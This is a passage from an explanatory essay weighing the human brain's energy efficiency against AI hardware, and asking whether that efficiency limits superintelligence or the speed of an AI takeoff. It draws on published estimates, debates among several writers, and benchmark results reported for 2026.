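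The case for adding evolution to the human side of the comparison is weaker, because anyone who does so should add it to the machine's side too. Zador and colleagues point out that evolution has already supplied a child's brain with its general layout and some useful starting connections, while developers usually start an artificial network with random weights. But AI developers are also products of evolution, and so are the people who wrote the text that the models learn from.

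Even on Altman's terms, counting evolution adds less energy than it seems to. Suppose 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years, each using 100 watts. Their total energy use, divided among the 8 billion people alive today, is about 330 megawatt-hours per person, less than 1% of the energy used in a 50-gigawatt-hour training run.

Altman's claim about single queries is more plausible. He puts a query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in about a minute, and many questions take a person longer than that to answer. However, the figure is OpenAI's own, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it predates GPT-5 and that energy use varies with the complexity of the query.

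MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the remark. One good reason to object is that people eat whether or not a machine answers their questions, so a data centre's electricity use adds to the energy people already consume. Someone planning a power grid should therefore count all of the machine's energy and almost none of the person's. An engineer comparing the efficiency of the two designs has more reason to compare the whole brain with the whole machine.

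The brain also keeps learning while it works. Most AI systems stop learning when their training ends, according to Zador and colleagues, and developers have to retrain them to update their knowledge. Olin-Ammentorp suggests that brains use little energy to learn partly because they change only the regions involved in an experience, whereas standard training adjusts every weight in the network.

### Why moving data uses so much energy

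According to a review of chip design that Wu and colleagues cite, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, but fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. By Olin-Ammentorp's estimates, that fetch uses enough energy to power between 4,500 and 45,000 synaptic events.

The weights have to be moved because the fastest memory takes up too much room to hold them all on the chip. It uses six transistors for each bit, and engineers have recently struggled to make it smaller. An H100 has only 50 megabytes of it in its main on-chip store, compared with 80 gigabytes of slower, denser memory beside the processor. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights fills 10 gigabytes, so nearly all of the weights have to move from the slower memory to the chip for every token. Batching saves energy by using each transfer for many users.

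Yang and Armour found that models ran more slowly and used more energy when data had to travel further. They tested two models that were too big for a single processor's fast memory, so most of the weights stayed in the host computer's memory and had to be transferred when needed. Compared with the trend for models that fitted, these runs took 7 to 19 times as long and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token. The models' scores hardly changed.

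The brain, as Cannell pointed out, never has to move its weights. Some designers avoid moving them in computers by dividing a model among many small processors, each of which keeps its share of the weights in its own fast memory. A large model then needs either a very large chip or many linked ones.

### What neuromorphic chips have shown

Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain in silicon. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, runs networks of artificial neurons that send spikes, and computes only when a spike arrives. Zador and colleagues say this saves substantial energy when few neurons are active at once. They add that wider use will require algorithms designed for such chips from the start, because pruning an ordinary network afterwards works less well.

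IBM's NorthPole chip keeps its weights next to the circuits that use them, though it doesn't use spikes. IBM researchers reported in 2023 that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with comparable technology. The network in that test was small enough to fit on one chip, so the result applies more to small models than to large ones. It is still good evidence that ordinary chips use much of their energy moving data between memory and processing.

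Leaving parts of a network idle can also save energy on ordinary chips. Half of the 86 models that Yang and Armour tested are "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their parts. Zador and colleagues write that today's language models use billions of parameters at every step regardless of the input, which is no longer true of many of them. Chung and colleagues found that one mixture-of-experts model, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, needed 3.6 times less energy per token than the similarly sized Qwen 3 32B.

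### How much room silicon has left

Each generation of chips uses less energy for the same work, though measured gains are smaller than the specifications suggest. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 at equal response speeds. The B200 used less energy in 88% of their language-model comparisons, and the median saving was 35%. According to Tom's Hardware, its successor, the Rubin chip, has five times the peak 4-bit speed of the previous generation, but it also draws about twice the power, by Sharma's figures.

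Users could save more energy by choosing models carefully. Yang and Armour plotted scores against energy use and found only 21 of 82 configurations on the Pareto frontier. The others typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well, and the worst used 27 times as much. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights also saved about a quarter of the energy with no measurable loss in score.

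This waste occurs partly because electricity is a small share of the total cost of a processor. Yang and Armour roughly estimate that processors costing $24,000 to $34,000 use $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year. Processor owners therefore have much less reason to save energy than an animal that has to find its own food.

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional processors could eventually perform about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as processors of that time. A Rubin chip's peak rate is also about 1/200 of that limit. A processor at the limit would perform nearly 70 times as many multiply-accumulates per joule as the brain performs synaptic events, using the upper figure for the brain. To do useful work at that efficiency, the processor would also need to be supplied with numbers without using far more energy than the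 arithmetic.

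## Whether an efficient brain sets a limit on intelligence

If the brain is as efficient as its admirers say, it may seem that no mind could be much more intelligent than a human one. The inference has three steps:

1. The brain is near a limit on energy efficiency.
2. The same limit applies to any mind that people could build.
3. A mind's ability depends on how many operations it gets from each joule.

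In the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a critic summarised Cannell's posts as claiming that AI can't reach extreme superhuman levels because humans are already near the limit. Cannell replied that he certainly doesn't believe that. His conclusion is about how fast AI will advance.

We can infer a limit on machine intelligence from the brain's efficiency only if the limit the brain is near also applies to machines. Some of the best evidence that the brain is near a limit, such as how little excess sodium pyramidal cells let in, concerns membranes and salt water, not silicon. The thermodynamic minimum applies to every machine, but the brain probably uses at least a million times more energy than that. Of these limits, only the practical one for conventional computers could both apply to machines and be close to the brain's energy use, and Cannell's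 argument that the brain is near it depends on how precise a synaptic event has to be.

Even a limit that covered both would not fix what a mind can do. Roughly,

useful results per second = power × operations per joule × useful results per operation.

If the brain is efficient, operations per joule would be hard to increase. A mind could still do more by using more power or by getting more out of each operation.

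Even if the brain's basic operations are efficient, it can use far more energy than a computer on a task such as arithmetic. Suppose a person takes five minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally. At 20 watts, the brain uses 6,000 joules. A computer that spends a few nanojoules fetching the numbers and storing the answer uses about a trillionth as much. Each synaptic event may be very efficient, but the brain needs an enormous number of them to do the multiplication.

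Cannell accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. He also excludes learned methods for discovering theories or designing algorithms. These are big exceptions, because much of what people hope for (or fear) from a superhuman mind is science and engineering, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for them.

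### Different abilities on the same power

People differ greatly in ability, although their brains contain the same kinds of cells and use similar amounts of power. A commenter on Cannell's essay cited the mathematician John von Neumann as proof that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive without using much more energy. In the later contest discussion, someone else suggested that some people are at least 100 times as productive at science as others.

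Cannell doubted that the difference is so large. In his view, von Neumann's example shows that a brain can learn unusually efficient ways to calculate, but not that it can be orders of magnitude more productive. Output can also exaggerate differences in ability. If a discovery takes ten steps, a scientist who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about 58 times as often as one who manages 60%. Few people would call the first scientist 58 times as intelligent.

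Some of the variation may also come from the tissue, since people differ in brain size and number of cortical neurons. Training is clearer evidence, because it changes what the same brain can do. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, discuss competitors who memorise long sequences, such as the order of a shuffled pack of cards. They typically imagine a walk through a familiar place and put each item somewhere along the route. The record holder in 2018 needed less than 13 seconds to inspect the pack. Learning this technique doesn't improve the brain's ion channels or reduce the energy each spike uses, so the improvement must come from how the brain organises its work.

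Human records set a minimum for what brain tissue can achieve, but they can't show how much more it could do if it were better organised, because every competitor has had a human brain. The commenter who brought up von Neumann also suggested that humans are merely the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, which would put us near the lowest level of intelligence needed to build one. Cannell agreed that being first would tell us little about the limits of biology.

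### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

The same method works for tasks that involve little movement. In one kind of competition, people inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The table gives this and other estimates from the paper.

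| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Estimates of how much information a person's behaviour expresses vary by a factor of ten, but this variation is small compared with the gap between behaviour and the senses. A single cone in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The brain therefore receives roughly 100 million times as much information as behaviour expresses.

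The estimate leaves out much of what the nervous system does. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, estimates that describing a person's basic posture takes about 465 bits a second. It assumes 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, measured ten times a second:

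14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465.

This estimate of the information in posture is too high because it treats each joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. A knee that is bent now will still be bent at the next measurement. The estimate also counts every position as equally likely, when some are more common than others.

Zheng and Meister deliberately leave out most such movement. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that their rate includes only differences that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, it includes which key is pressed but not how hard, because only the choice of key changes the text. The figure of 10 bits a second therefore better describes the rate of deliberate choices than the brain's total output.

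### Why behaviour is so slow

Zheng and Meister reject the explanation that neurons are such poor devices that the brain needs huge numbers of them to do anything. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and the activity of one neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can. A single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second if it fires a few times a second and each spike carries 2 bits.

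A shortage of neurons doesn't explain it either. Simulated circuits with only 2,000 neurons can reproduce much of how monkeys make simple decisions about what they see. A fruit fly flies, courts, fights and finds food with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion, roughly 5,000 times as many. Psychologists often say that mental tasks compete for a limited resource, but in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that he and Zheng found no good proposal for what that resource is.

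Zheng and Meister think much of the gap arises because the senses process many things in parallel while thought handles one thing at a time. People at a party follow a single conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Human thought may have inherited this design from early nervous systems, which probably steered a single body towards food and so never had to follow several routes at once.

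If so, the brain could be organised much better than it is. A chess player who could examine 100 lines of play simultaneously would have a large advantage, and nothing known about neurons rules out a brain that does this with the same kinds of cells.

Bits measure how many options a choice rules out, not how hard the choice was. Specifying one of 32 legal moves in a chess position takes at most 5 bits, whether a beginner or a grandmaster chooses it. At 10^14 synaptic events a second, the brain has about 10^13 for every bit of behaviour, and many of them may be needed to make the right choice.

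The neurons that seem idle may also serve a purpose that experiments haven't tested. Making tea involves about 45 small tasks, each requiring different visual information and movements. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain may need its billions of neurons to switch between such tasks within a fraction of a second. Most experiments give an animal the same simple choice over and over, so they wouldn't show whether the neurons are needed for switching.

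The brain's memory raises the same problem. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the synapses can hold about 50,000 gigabytes, so they conclude that the brain has far more storage than it needs. Cannell starts from a similar capacity but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he assumes that the senses deliver a million bits a second after compression. Over a billion seconds, that comes to about 10^15 bits, which is roughly what he thinks the synapses can hold.

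These estimates of lifetime input differ by a factor of about 30,000, mainly because Cannell counts what reaches the senses and Zheng and Meister count what people can later use. Neither measures how much the brain learns. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds little, since kittens raised among vertical stripes acquire only about 2 bits about the angles in their surroundings. But that is a very simple fact, and learning to recognise thousands of faces and places may take much more information.

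None of this means machines must be slow. Zheng and Meister expect them to reach thousands of bits a second and to excel at every task people now do, "simply because" computing power keeps doubling. More computing power isn't enough, since a faster computer still needs software that can do the task. But a designer can make a machine run several lines of thought in parallel without waiting for evolution to change how the brain is organized.

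### Machines can use more than 20 watts

The body limits how much power the brain can use. Steven Byrnes, the physicist who took part in the contest, pointed out that even living tissue could exceed that limit. If engineers learned to grow brains in vats, they could make them much larger than a person could carry and cool them with chilled liquid. Cannell replied that such brains would take too long to train. Nobody can build one yet, but the example shows that some of the brain's constraints come from the body rather than from neurons.

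Power is much easier to increase in electronic machines. Byrnes considered a computer that performed as well as a person but used 1,000 times the brain's power. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. He noted that this is well below his local minimum wage.

Existing data centres use far more power. In its September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research institute Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts.

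| System | Power | Number of brains on the same power | Electricity per hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 1 | $0.002 |
| Byrnes's example | 20 kilowatts | 1,000 | $2 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | 47 million | $95,000 |

Neither calculation measures ability. Byrnes assumes that the machine performs as well as a person and calculates only what its electricity would cost. The figure of 47 million compares only power use, so it would be the same for an electric furnace that drew 946 megawatts. If a human-level system needed 20 kilowatts, Colossus 2 could power about 47,000 of them, but only if someone knew how to write the software.

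Adding up brains is also a poor guide to the hardest problems a system can solve. Forty-seven million people can do far more work than one person, but they may not find a proof that none of them would find alone. The rough formula has the same weakness because it treats results as additive.

The calculations show that a machine could be less efficient than the brain and still be economic. For $20 an hour, an employer could buy 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's power, though the machine's other costs would leave less money for power. Cannell estimated that a copy of a brain-sized AI would use about 1 kilowatt, with power and cooling costing around $2,000 a year and the hardware perhaps $20,000 to rent. He agreed with much of Byrnes's argument but made an exception for robots, where energy efficiency matters much more. A robot that had to carry its own 20-kilowatt computer and batteries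 would be badly limited.

### Copies, speed and better methods

Developers can copy a trained AI in the time it takes to transfer its weights, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. If one copy learns a better method, the developers can give its weights to all the others, so improvements spread much faster among AIs than among people.

Cannell argues that a brain-sized network on ordinary processors would not think a million times faster than a brain, even though chips switch about a million times faster than neurons. He estimates that the network would need about 1,000 processors just to hold its weights. Those processors would spend most of their time reading the weights from memory, and could use each reading to run about 1,000 copies of the network. Adding more processors would then produce more copies, each running at about the speed of a brain.

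The newer Rubin chips give a similar result. One chip can read its whole memory in about 13 milliseconds, so a network that filled many chips could use every weight about 75 times a second. The brain takes roughly 10 milliseconds for each stage of processing. The chips' read time constrains a machine that has as many weights as the brain has synapses and uses all of them at every step. It constrains a model much less if the model is smaller or uses only some of its weights at a time, as many language models now do.

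Large numbers of AI copies could matter a great deal even at human speed. Cannell estimated that the world's entire energy output could support a few billion AIs thinking at human speed, or millions thinking 1,000 times faster. Someone in the discussion asked whether a million scientists of Einstein's ability, working at 1,000 times normal speed, wouldn't outperform all human scientists combined. The time needed for experiments might slow them down, but the brain's energy efficiency wouldn't prevent them from doing so.

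Better methods can also raise ability without any change in hardware. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put many AI tests on a common scale and estimated that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls over time as developers find better methods. In the rough formula, better methods increase the useful results per operation, which a limit on operations per joule doesn't restrict.

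### Birds and aeroplanes

Aeroplanes are the usual example of a machine that outperforms an animal despite being less energy-efficient. A commenter on Cannell's essay observed that birds fly a long way on each calorie, but an aeroplane that burns more energy can still be cheaper to run if jet fuel is cheap. An aeroplane is also much better for crossing the Atlantic quickly, however much energy it uses.

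Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses the comparison between birds and planes to criticise a common argument that advanced AI is far away. Evolution tends to produce designs that are complex, mysterious and efficient, even where a simple and inefficient design would work almost as well. The brain's complexity and efficiency are therefore almost no evidence that a machine with similar abilities would be hard to build.

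Kokotajlo later told Cannell that energy efficiency isn't relevant to predicting AI. Cannell objected that a design using a billion times the brain's energy would be too expensive to train. Kokotajlo joked that a design consuming a billion kilograms of cheese every second would also fail, but nobody forecasts AI by its cheese efficiency. He accepted that a billionfold disadvantage would matter but argued that a thousandfold one wouldn't. Cannell agreed with both claims, so they disagreed mainly about what "relevant" meant.

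The analogy between birds and aeroplanes illustrates that efficiency and performance are different, but it can't show that a particular superhuman mind is possible. People could measure whether an aeroplane was faster than a bird, but there is no similar single measure of intelligence. Early aircraft designers also understood lift and thrust much better than anyone now understands general reasoning.

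### Whether efficiency means a slower takeoff

Cannell's own inference is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the brain were a million times less efficient than practical limits allow, computer hardware could improve another millionfold after matching it. He estimates that this would take about two decades at the usual rate of progress, and AI that designed its own hardware might do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, machines will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, which leaves less room for a sudden jump.

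This argument about one route to rapid progress is reasonable, and other evidence partly supports it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that conventional processors could eventually perform about 200 times as many operations per joule as a Rubin chip does at its peak. An AI that redesigned those processors could therefore improve their efficiency by a factor of about 200, but not a million.

Critics in the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* pointed to other routes to a fast takeoff. An AI could rewrite its own code to improve its algorithms, regardless of how thermodynamically efficient its hardware is. It could also run on more chips, or help develop optical links, reversible computers or computers made of living tissue. One critic argued that Cannell has to rule out all of these routes, because a fast takeoff needs only one.

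Cannell denied that he had to prove so much. He compared himself to someone checking whether a planned bomb test will set fire to the atmosphere. That person doesn't need to show that no future device ever could. Cannell was arguing against a particular scenario, in which an AI on ordinary hardware rewrites itself and becomes vastly more capable almost at once. He also thought the brain's software was fairly efficient, but admitted that this part of his case was "softer and less quantitative".

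His best reply was to note in 2023 that NVIDIA didn't yet make a million high-end processors a year, and that even a tenfold increase would take time. Building factories, power stations and data centres does take years. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could expand its hardware overnight, but it would hold even if the brain were extremely wasteful.

If the brain is efficient, it can't be doing much more computing than one would estimate from its 20 watts, so a machine needs less computing to match it. Cannell himself drew this conclusion and described it as an argument that human-level AI will arrive soon. He expects "mostly smooth continuous (but crazy transformative) progress" until around 2048, so he isn't forecasting that human intelligence is near a ceiling.

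### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that a superintelligence built with present technology would need more energy than highly industrialised countries can supply. They reach this conclusion by multiplying two factors. Present computers, they argue, are orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, and a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population, not just one person, because human progress depends on many people working together. They allow that new technology, such as hardware modelled on the brain, could reduce the energy needed.

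The conclusion depends almost entirely on the numbers used. Suppose a machine needs 20 kilowatts to match one person, as in Byrnes's example. Matching all eight billion people would take 160 terawatts, more than 30 times the world's power production, which Cannell puts at just under 5 terawatts. Matching a million leading scientists would take 20 gigawatts, about as much as 21 data centres the size of Colossus 2. That would be very expensive but not impossible, and a million scientists who shared everything they learned would meet many people's definition of a superintelligence.

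The assumption that machines are this inefficient is also out of date for some tasks. On competition mathematics problems, the best language models already use less energy per correct answer than a student's brain does, though others use much more. If matching a person took 20 watts instead of 20 kilowatts, a machine equal to all of humanity would need 160 gigawatts, about 3% of that world total.

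Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* argues that the energy needed to imitate a brain neuron by neuron is a poor guide to the energy needed by an AI with a different design. Such an AI could work directly with high-level concepts, as a calculator works with numbers, without simulating billions of spikes. It would need as much energy as an imitation brain only if the human way of thinking were the best one or the easiest to build. Sandberg doesn't show that every kind of thought can be compressed like this, so his argument weakens the case for a limit but doesn't rule one out.

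### The evidence from 2026

Recent results are hard to reconcile with the idea that energy limits intelligence to near the human level. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*).

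ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was 0.5% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Chips improved far less over this period. Moving from NVIDIA's H100 to its B200 typically cut language models' energy use by about a third. Most of the progress on these tests must therefore have come from better methods, more computing or both. Energy per operation wasn't what had limited the earlier models.

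*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) also compares two results from the same day. The model's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it ran with software that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. The weights were the same, so the improvement came from how the system organised its work, much as memory champions benefit from their technique. The higher-scoring setup may also have used more computing, so the improvement isn't purely a gain in efficiency.

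High scores on two tests don't show that a system is more intelligent than people in general, and the foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. People solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment with brains that run on 20 watts, but the scores don't measure how much energy the model used. A modest improvement can also raise a model's score sharply if it takes the model past the level needed to solve most of the problems.

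Energy could still slow AI down at a much larger scale. A system 1,000 times the size of Colossus 2 would draw 946 gigawatts, around a fifth of Cannell's figure for the world's power production. If its processors were also 200 times as efficient as a Rubin chip, it could perform 200,000 times as many operations as a Rubin data centre of Colossus 2's present size. Going further would require much more electricity, a different kind of computer or better software. This limit comes from the world's power supply and the physics of chips, so it doesn't depend on how much power the human brain uses.
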